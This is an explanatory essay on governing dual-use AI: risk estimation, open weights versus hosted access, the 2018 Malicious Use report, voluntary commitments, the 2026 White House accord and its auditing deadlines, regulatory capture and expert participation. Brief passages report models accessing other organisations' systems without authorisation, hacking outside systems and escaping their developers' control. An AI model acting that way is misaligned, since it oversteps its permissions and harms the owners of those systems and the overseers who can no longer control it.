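# Joint Rule-Making for Dual-Use AI and Access to Powerful Systems

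## Dual-use AI and the two questions it raises

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same capability. Computer security is a clear example. Large programs contain flaws that their programmers did not notice, and some of those flaws let an outsider take control of the machine. An AI system can use the same analysis to find such a flaw for the program's owner, who can then repair it, or for an intruder, who can use it to break in.

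*MiST* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, warns that better analysis of vulnerabilities may also make attacks easier. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing requests by topic is too crude, since the same help can support both honest work and misuse.

Governments and AI companies therefore face two questions: whether to write the rules for powerful AI together, and who should get to use the strongest systems. Both questions matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

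### What "dual-use" means

The term "dual-use" is older than the worry about AI, and its meaning depends on who is using it. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its export regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that have both civil and military purposes. The regulation lists them under headings such as nuclear materials, electronics, computers and lasers, and exporters need authorisation to send a listed item abroad. The American export-control definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, is a little wider. It covers items that have civil applications and can also be used for terrorism, military purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

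In research ethics, "dual use" distinguishes beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever causes the harm. *Limits of Dual Use*, an exchange among specialists published in Issues in Science and Technology, dates this second sense to 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created an extremely lethal pox virus. No army was involved, and a terrorist could have copied the work without one. The US government's 2012 policy covered life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, the environment or national security. In practice, it applied to only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The policy is summarised in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

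Current U.S. rules define dangerous research by its outcomes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven, including making a biological agent more transmissible, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct agent. It bars federal funding for work that seeks or risks those outcomes and could seriously harm society. The prohibition mostly excludes purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once someone proposes to make or modify the agent. It therefore treats an AI system that designs a pathogen quite differently from a laboratory that builds it, although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

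For AI, the broad sense of "dual-use", which covers anything that can both benefit and harm, is more useful than the export-law sense, which separates civilian from military uses. A ransomware gang, for example, is a civilian organisation that does harm. In *The limits of dual use* (2018), Tara Mahfoud and three co-authors objected that the term misleads people into assuming a clean civilian-military split, and proposed that regulators name specific harmful uses instead. That objection counts against the export-law sense, but the broad sense has the opposite fault of covering almost everything.

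### A knife, a pathogen study and a general-purpose model

A kitchen knife is dual-use on the broad definition because it can be used to cook or to kill, yet hardly anyone wants its users vetted. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* reports the philosopher John Forge's distinction between purpose-built and improvised weapons, under which the knife counts as improvised. The distinction helps little with a pathogen study, since nobody designed that as a weapon either.

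A better test comes from the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, whom *Dual-use decision making* quotes. They measure the danger of a piece of research by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be:

danger = p × D

Here p is the probability and D the size of the harm. Suppose that one knife in a million kills one person. The expected harm is then 0.000001 deaths per knife. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts a 2005 paper that estimated that botulinum toxin in the milk supply could kill 400,000 people. The paper was published to show how to protect the supply. If it had the same one-in-a-million chance of leading to such an attack, the expected harm would be 0.4 deaths, 400,000 times the figure for the knife. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a study that almost nobody will misuse can deserve more attention than an object that people misuse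 every day.

The formula leaves out benefits, which a regulator would have to weigh against the danger, and its inputs are rough even in biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes research into how a common drug works, which looks harmless but could help someone make a microbe resistant to the drug. Still, a reviewer of a pathogen study has one organism and a short list of outcomes to consider.

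A general-purpose model has no such list. The reviewer would need to add up p × D over every harmful use by every kind of user, then do the same for the benefits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called AI dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is. The model that finds a flaw in a web server may also translate contracts and help a student with chemistry, and banning it removes all of these uses.

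*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes from this that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is impossible, because they are the same technology in different settings. Nuclear technology is different. Civilian nuclear power runs on low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors have a physical difference to measure. The paper's premise seems largely right for general-purpose models, but its conclusion is too strong, because a rule can distinguish between users even when the technology is the same. A company can give a model to a hospital's security team and refuse it to an anonymous customer. Whether it can restrict access reliably depends on what it provides to the customers it approves.

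### Weights, hosted services and safeguards

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. The process of setting these weights, called training, is enormously expensive for a frontier model. The trained weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

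A developer can publish a model's files, which makes the model "open-weight", or keep them and sell a hosted service. A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Researchers use the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself.

A safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use harder to carry out or easier to detect. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check customers' identities, or monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. How long these safeguards last depends on who holds the model's weights. The provider of a hosted service can quickly tighten a filter or close an account. Someone who downloads the weights has full control of the model from then on, as *Data Governance for Generative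 and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and can undo the training that made it refuse requests, even if the licence forbids this.

Copying makes the problem worse because duplicating weights costs almost nothing compared with training them, and no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have saved. Brundage and colleagues described a milder version of this problem in 2018, when other groups were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. They contrasted software with hardware such as drones and powerful computers, which may be expensive for attackers to obtain.

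People also discover some uses of a system only after training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that testing before release cannot identify everything a system can do, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes one reason, "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability that come from outside the usual training process. For example, letting a model compute for longer on each question helped to produce the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024. Such gains cost little compared with training, so many people can obtain them.

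This weakens any rule that relies on testing a model before release. Testers may fail to draw out a capability that users later find, or they may find it and be unable to suppress it. The more powerful the hidden capability, the more harm a miss can do. In the formula, the sum gains new entries after the decision to release. A provider that hosts the model can respond when that happens, but with open weights the response has to come from better defences or the law.

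### The 2018 report that posed both questions

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predates all the systems now in dispute and is best read as history. It began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants then discussed possible attacks and defences in groups. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable. The paper then went through months of drafting and comment.

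The report came out in February 2018 with 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018), *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Most were academics. Others worked at OpenAI, the security company Endgame, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Two of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. None of the 26 authors or the listed workshop participants gave a government body as an affiliation, so the call for officials and researchers to work together came from the researchers' side.

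Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in 2023. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, enable new ones, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. Automated discovery of software flaws was one of their scenarios.

The first two of their four recommendations answered a vicious circle that workshop participants had described. Policymakers who lack technical understanding write poor rules. Researchers, afraid that talk of misuse will damage their field's reputation or invite premature regulation, stay away from the subject, and the rules get no better. The other two set aims for the wider AI community, policy professionals included. The four recommendations were:

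1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to study, prevent and limit malicious uses. They should also avoid measures that hold up research, unless the benefits are likely to justify it.
2. Researchers and engineers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow good practice from areas with longer experience of dual-use problems, above all computer security. The leading example was red teaming, in which experts attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
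4. The discussion should take in more people, including civil society, national security experts, businesses that use AI, ethicists and the general public.

The first of these calls for collaboration with "technical researchers", who need not work for AI companies, and it does not propose that they draft the rules. It therefore falls well short of joint rule-making, meaning any arrangement in which officials and AI developers both help to draft the rules that developers will follow. The closest thing to joint rule-making is a remark in an appendix that legal and policy institutions should be willing to hand some responsibility for safety to the AI community, while also intervening themselves.

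The access question appears in the research agenda, where "openness models" are one of four priority areas. In 2018, machine-learning researchers published most of their results, often with code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. They suggested investigating mechanisms such as assessing a result's risks before publishing it, or sharing hazardous work only among trusted organisations, which could, for instance, use AI-based hacking research to find vulnerabilities. In the appendix, they also advised great caution about extending export controls from cryptography to AI.

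The most developed idea was central-access licensing, which is close to how hosted services now work. Customers use a capability on the provider's machines, under terms and conditions, and never receive the code. The provider can limit how fast they use it, so that sending a million personalised scam emails becomes slow or expensive, and it has a legal claim against customers who break the terms. The examples at the time, image recognition and software that judges the mood of a text, were modest.

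Brundage and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks. An attacker might reconstruct a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Outsiders, including well-meaning researchers, could no longer inspect the technology. The scheme would work only until outsiders could build the same thing. It would concentrate power in the few organisations that run the service, and some workshop participants considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report also warns against citing misuse to justify secrecy that actually protects a company's competitive position.

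Ideas listed as research topics in 2018 had become practice by 2026. That year, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and US Executive Order 14409 provided for chosen partners to get early access to models with strong cyber capabilities.

### Two questions, four positions

Brundage and colleagues were firm about cooperation but undecided about openness. These positions are consistent because an answer to one question does not settle the other. The table gives an example of each combination of answers.

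| | Wide access | Tight access |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials and developers write the rules together** | They agree on safety tests, and anyone may download a model that passes | They draft vetting criteria, and only users who meet them get the strongest models |
| **Officials write the rules themselves** | A legislature sets penalties for misuse and leaves developers free to publish weights | An agency sets licence conditions and can block a release |

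Reasonable people could hold any of the four positions. Someone who thinks that only developers understand the models well enough to write workable tests, and that restricting access gives too much power to a few companies, would favour joint rules and wide access. Another person may agree about developers' expertise but fear misuse more than concentrated power, and so want joint rules with tight access.

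Many people who want officials to write the rules themselves fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the interests of the regulated industry. This fear is consistent with wanting a strict licensing agency, but also with wanting open release, since established companies might use a role in drafting the rules to shut out rivals who publish their models' weights.

The table simplifies both choices. Developers can also write rules for themselves without government officials, and there are many levels of access between a public download and access for a few vetted users. The two questions overlap when a rule governs access, because a developer who helps draft it is helping to decide who its own customers and competitors will be.

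## Writing rules jointly: forms, reasons and objections

Officials and companies can write rules together in very different ways. A company that comments on a draft regulation has some influence over it, but a company has much more influence over a voluntary pledge if it helps to word the pledge and then hires the firm that checks whether it kept it. These arrangements can differ in who drafts the text, who decides its final content, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether the public can read it.

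### Five forms

In a consultation, officials write a draft, publish it and invite comments, then settle the final text themselves. American agencies make many of their regulations this way, under a procedure called notice and comment. Companies can send evidence and object to particular clauses, but they don't write the text.

Negotiated rule-making brings the affected parties in earlier. Under a 1990 US statute, an agency can set up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, with seats for industry, other affected groups and the agency. The committee tries to agree on a draft, which by default every interest represented must accept. The agency then publishes a proposal for comment as usual, and can still depart from the committee's draft.

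Under government-endorsed self-regulation, companies promise to follow certain practices and the government publicly supports the promise, often after helping to write it. No agency can fine a company for breaking the promise. The promise is usually public, but evidence that companies are keeping it may not be.

In delegated auditing, a law or pledge states a general aim, such as adequate security, and a private auditor judges whether a company has met it. Because the aim rarely specifies what counts as adequate, the auditor in practice writes much of the rule.

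Finally, legislators or an agency can write the rules themselves. Companies will still lobby, but they have no share in the drafting.

| Form | Who drafts | Who decides | Legally binding? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Officials | Officials, after comments | Yes, if it ends in a regulation | Yes |
| Negotiated rule-making | A committee of officials, industry and other groups | The agency | Yes, once the agency issues the rule | Yes |
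| Government-endorsed self-regulation | Companies, often with officials | Companies | No | The promise usually, compliance often not |
| Delegated auditing | Officials or companies set the aim, auditors fill in the detail | The auditor | Only if a law requires the audit | Often not |
| Government-written rules | Officials or legislators | Officials or legislators | Yes | Normally |

Negotiated rule-making is clearly joint rule-making, and so is self-regulation when officials help with the wording. Consultation falls just short because participants comment on the text rather than draft it. Real arrangements often mix these forms. For example, independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies were among those who commented on it.

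### From the 2023 pledges to the testing agreements

The United States began with self-regulation. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, to let outsiders take part in the testing, to protect their models' weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments, which more companies joined later, carried no penalties.

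The next step came in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its testers access to their major new models before and after release. The unit was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, after President Donald Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. By June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* was describing frontier developers in general as having partnered with the centre.

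Under these agreements, the companies set up the system and the state does the checking, which is roughly the reverse of delegated auditing. The arrangement can work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within a business day. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the testers' findings could stop cooperating.

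In spring 2026 the White House began to consider firmer oversight of AI, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how good a model could be at breaking into computer systems. The New York Times reported in early May that officials were thinking about a working group to oversee testing before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) gives the reaction of Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Aguirre took the plan as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

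In June Trump ordered officials to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Under the framework, which is still voluntary, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and a group of officials from several parts of the administration reviews it.

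This framework doesn't fit easily into any row of the table. Officials drafted it, a few companies heard it and accepted it, nobody has to follow it, and the public cannot read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. That seems right, at least for outsiders who want to know whether a company complied. Some tests may be worth keeping secret, since a published test of hacking ability can help a developer train a model to pass it, or give attackers ideas. That is a reason to withhold the test questions, but it hardly explains why the public cannot see which kinds of model the framework covers.

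### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short public document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

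The accord came after a run of incidents in which models reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
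2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties.

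Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. When asked about bad actors, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch them. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers and is therefore one of the few agencies that might bring a legal case over a broken public promise.

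The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thought it left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

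#### The task force and its deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry the work forward. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how its leaders divided the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early.

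The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but did not say what they would do about either. At its first meeting, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including biosecurity and dual-use applications.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would give companies a larger role in drafting the standards. It could also make the standards stricter, depending on whether the body had the power to punish its members.

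The accord contained no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI among the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
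| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and aim to convene the independent board committee that will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. By January an outsider will be able to ask who the auditor is, which nobody could usefully ask in September. But the commitments are mostly about setting things up. The companies must hire auditors by a set date, though Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies say only that they "aim to" hold it, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

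The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. This may be harmless, since auditors can help design controls as well as inspect them. But it means that the first auditors, while working for the company they audit, could shape the standards they later apply.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the related problem of who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit commercially if the accord favoured auditors with credentials, but the question is still a good one. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The December commitments include none of the usual remedies, which are to have someone else choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance,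 or re-check a sample of the audits.

### The argument for writing rules together

The case for joint rule-making is stronger than the accord's loose wording might suggest. It runs roughly like this:

1. Developers know things about their systems that officials do not.
2. Rules written without that knowledge will misfire, by banning harmless things or missing dangerous ones.
3. Companies comply better with rules they helped to write.
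4. Officials can write rules with companies without losing their independence.
5. So officials and developers should write the rules together.

Premises 1 and 2 do not establish the conclusion on their own. If officials only need knowledge, they can hold a consultation, or require companies to answer questions, and then write the rule themselves. To justify giving developers a share of the drafting, a supporter needs to show either that the important knowledge emerges only during drafting or that premise 3 is true. If premise 4 is false, the other premises may not matter much, because companies could use the process to weaken the rules.

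### Who knows what

Developers know things about their models that officials don't. They see a model during training, run it for months before anyone outside does, and keep the records of what went wrong. Trump made a version of this argument when he defended self-policing, telling reporters that the models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to get into.

But officials also know things that developers may not. OpenAI's blueprint (published on 2 June 2026, according to Khan's 2026 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) credits the federal government with capabilities that no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can measure how well its model answers questions about a pathogen, but it may not know whether a hostile group is trying to obtain that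 pathogen or which step the group is stuck on. Estimating p, the probability of a bad outcome in the earlier formula, requires both kinds of knowledge.

This supports cooperation, but it is a poor argument for leaving safety to the companies, and it doesn't settle who should write the rules. Carmakers know more about their cars than the government does, yet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls itself, publishes the results and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses this example to show how differently AI is tested.

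The analogy is imperfect. A car crash is easy to define, and a crash test designed this year will still make sense in five years. AI tests go out of date quickly, and a tester may need a developer's help even to get a model to perform as well as it can. That is a reason to work closely with developers on the tests, but less clearly a reason to let them choose the pass mark.

Developers may also withhold what they know. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside the company knew about the risk, but officials did not learn of it in time. A legal duty to report, or protection for employees who speak up, might have prevented that, but giving the company a role in drafting the rules would not have.

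### Whether outside rules misfire

Rules written without enough technical knowledge sometimes go wrong. For example, in 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, agreed to export controls on "intrusion software". Security researchers feared the controls would also restrict their defensive work.

The speed of AI development adds another problem. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters in September 2026 that technological change had made obsolete the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. But Johnson also blamed an "elusive" consensus, which has nothing to do with technical knowledge, and a rule that developers help to write can go out of date just as fast. A law would probably last longer if it required a company to show that its safeguards work and let a regulator update the tests,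 instead of naming a particular test.

Involving developers does not guarantee a clear rule either. The August framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither phrase was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. The largest American developers agreed to this text, but they may have had little chance to change it, in which case the framework is weak evidence against joint drafting. It does suggest that consulting a few developers late and in private is not enough to prevent gaps.

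### Evidence on negotiated rules

The best-studied form of joint rule-making is negotiated rule-making. Its supporters expected agencies to finish rules sooner and face fewer lawsuits afterwards, because opponents would already have settled their differences during the negotiations.

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using the record of US federal agencies since the 1980s. He mainly compared rules within the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure more than most agencies. The EPA's negotiated rules took a little under three years on average, only slightly less than its rules in general. Opponents challenged six of its 12 completed negotiated rules in court, a higher proportion than for the agency's significant rules overall. Coglianese concluded that negotiation had not saved appreciable time or reduced litigation.

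Philip Harter, a lawyer and mediator who had championed negotiated rule-making, disputed this in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). Harter argued that Coglianese had counted cases in which the committee never reached full agreement or the agency later departed from what the committee had agreed. Lawsuits over such rules are weak evidence of whether agreement prevents lawsuits. Harter also objected to how Coglianese measured time and to treating minor, quickly settled challenges like serious ones. Coglianese defended the original findings in a published response.

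Coglianese and Harter both have a point, because they were answering different questions. Coglianese's count is the right one for an agency deciding whether to start a negotiation, since the agency needs to know how negotiations turn out on average, including the ones that fail. Harter's is closer to the right one for judging what a genuine agreement achieves. Neither count can settle much with 12 rules, and agencies did not choose at random which rules to negotiate. Negotiation would look worse than it is if they picked the most contentious rules, and better if they picked those where a deal already seemed likely.

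In 2000, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had taken part in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated rated both the process and the resulting rules more highly. This is some evidence that negotiating a rule makes people more willing to accept it. But someone who helped write a rule is likely to think well of it, and the interviews could not show whether the public was better off.

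None of these studies directly measured compliance, the subject of premise 3. The 2023 AI commitments offer a more direct test, since the companies had agreed to them voluntarily. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

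The scores probably understate what companies did, because a company can guard its weights well without describing how. We also can't tell from them how the same companies would have behaved under a binding rule they had no part in writing. Still, the scores are lower than a supporter of premise 3 would have hoped, because companies that agreed to a promise did not reliably even show that they had kept it.

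The EPA's experience is also difficult to apply to the accord. A negotiating committee at the EPA could include environmental groups and state officials as well as industry, and its proposal could become a binding regulation after public comment. Only the president and six companies signed the accord. Even if Harter is right about negotiated rule-making, the accord lacks the features that were supposed to make it work.

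### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who rely on companies for information tend to see problems as the companies do, and those who hope to work in the industry later have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves because it can protect them from competitors.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in American AI policy and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The channel they mentioned most, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers treat as important.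 Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

The study's seventeen interviews can identify ways that influence might work, but they cannot measure how often it changes a rule. The experts may also have been unusually alert to the problem. If the experts are right, though, much of the influence comes before anyone starts drafting. Keeping developers out of the drafting room would therefore not prevent capture, and letting them in would not necessarily give them much influence they lacked before.

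The August framework shows why smaller companies worry. Nolan reported that only a handful of firms attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though the review is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The evidence that the framework favours the large companies is mixed, though. Leaving out open-weight models also spares their developers a review of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up. The review may also burden large companies, since reports suggested that their own staff would have limited access to a model while it was under way. So the framework may not be captured in the sense of serving its largest participants, but outsiders cannot check this without the text.

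### The demand for binding rules, and the reply

On 16 September 2026, two weeks before the accord, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to US Senate leaders and members. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, asked that any federal framework let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for Congress not to override stronger state laws.

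The signatories based their argument largely on the companies' record. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers, and held that companies had not been fully open about models escaping their control. They accepted that voluntary agreements had brought some progress on transparency, but objected that these reach only as far as the companies allow. The later accord did not resolve this objection, because it included the independent audits they had asked for but left the companies to carry them out.

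The letter is compatible with some kinds of joint work. A government that sets the standards can consult developers about them, and could negotiate a draft with them, as long as it keeps the final decision and the power to enforce it. The signatories reject letting companies decide. In public arguments about "working with industry", people often fail to distinguish this from consultation or negotiation.

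The most practical reply is that the government lacks the staff and speed to do the job. The Commerce Department's testing centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If EPA rules took around three years each, a regulation begun when a model came out might not be finished until several newer models were out. The accord's signatories, by contrast, are due to have minimum standards in place about four months after signing.

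The point about speed is serious and counts against writing every technical detail into a regulation. The point about staff is weaker because Congress could change it. Britain spends about eight times as much, and OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A testing body's small size would be a poor reason to rely on the companies it tests if the government had chosen to underfund it.

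The two sides could also split the work. Congress could require testing and incident reporting, which it can do without understanding any particular model, and leave a regulator to update the technical standards with developers' help. The bills before Congress differ on how much power such a regulator should have. Until one passes, the federal government has little beyond voluntary commitments. A weak commitment with a deadline is better than nothing, but it may remove the pressure for anything stronger.

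### Independence from the White House

Premise 4 concerns independence from companies, but an agency can also lose its independence to politicians. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the change necessary.

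In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre was already in a weak position. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, a replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

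Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Political control would then give companies another route to capture, because they could persuade the president instead of the testers. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre could become both more powerful and less independent.

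Neither report describes a case of anyone changing a finding. But while the centre's reports remain unpublished, people outside the government have little chance of spotting such a case. Publishing the reports regularly, with dangerous details removed, would make it harder for companies or politicians to hide an unwelcome result.

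## Which experts should take part

Experts in other fields, like AI developers, know things that officials don't. A virologist can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a hospital engineer knows which machines on a ward run software that nobody has updated in years. Few of these people work for AI companies, and none of them signed the White House accord.

Experts might deserve a role in writing the rules because they know something that developers and officials do not, are independent of the companies, or would suffer if a rule failed. These reasons favour different people, so a panel chosen well for one of them can still fall short on the others.

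### Three reasons for a wide pool

Computer security offers a good example of missing knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls this sensible but notes that such a model works best on software that resembles its training data, such as major browsers. It is probably weaker on medical devices and industrial control systems, but an attacker who knows those systems well could make up for this by guiding it. Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to check those systems.

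Independence matters for experts who check developers' claims, but those who supply missing knowledge don't have to be independent. A control-systems engineer who owns Anthropic shares can still explain how a water plant works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes developers' own testers and paid contractors from third parties, who have no commercial tie to the developer. A statistician who knows nothing about viruses could do useful work as a third party, for example by checking whether a company reported all its test results or only the favorable ones.

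It is fair to give a say to the people who bear the risk. If Anthropic overlooks a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, patients may be harmed, and as Schneier on Security observes, they never had a say. How much risk to accept for what benefit is not a technical question, so patients should help answer it even though they may have nothing technical to add. Being independent does not qualify a professor of computer science to answer it for them.

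| Reason | Who it selects | Who it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Specialists in the field at risk, whoever employs them | Independent auditors from other fields, and the public |
| Independence | People with no commercial tie to a developer | Most people who have built a frontier model |
| A say for those who bear the risk | Patients, workers and consumers, or people they choose to speak for them | Experts who represent nobody |

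Experts who are both knowledgeable and independent are hardest to find for frontier models. Most people who know how to train one have worked at a company that does it, and many still hold shares in that company. A panel could hear them as witnesses and have others draft the rules.

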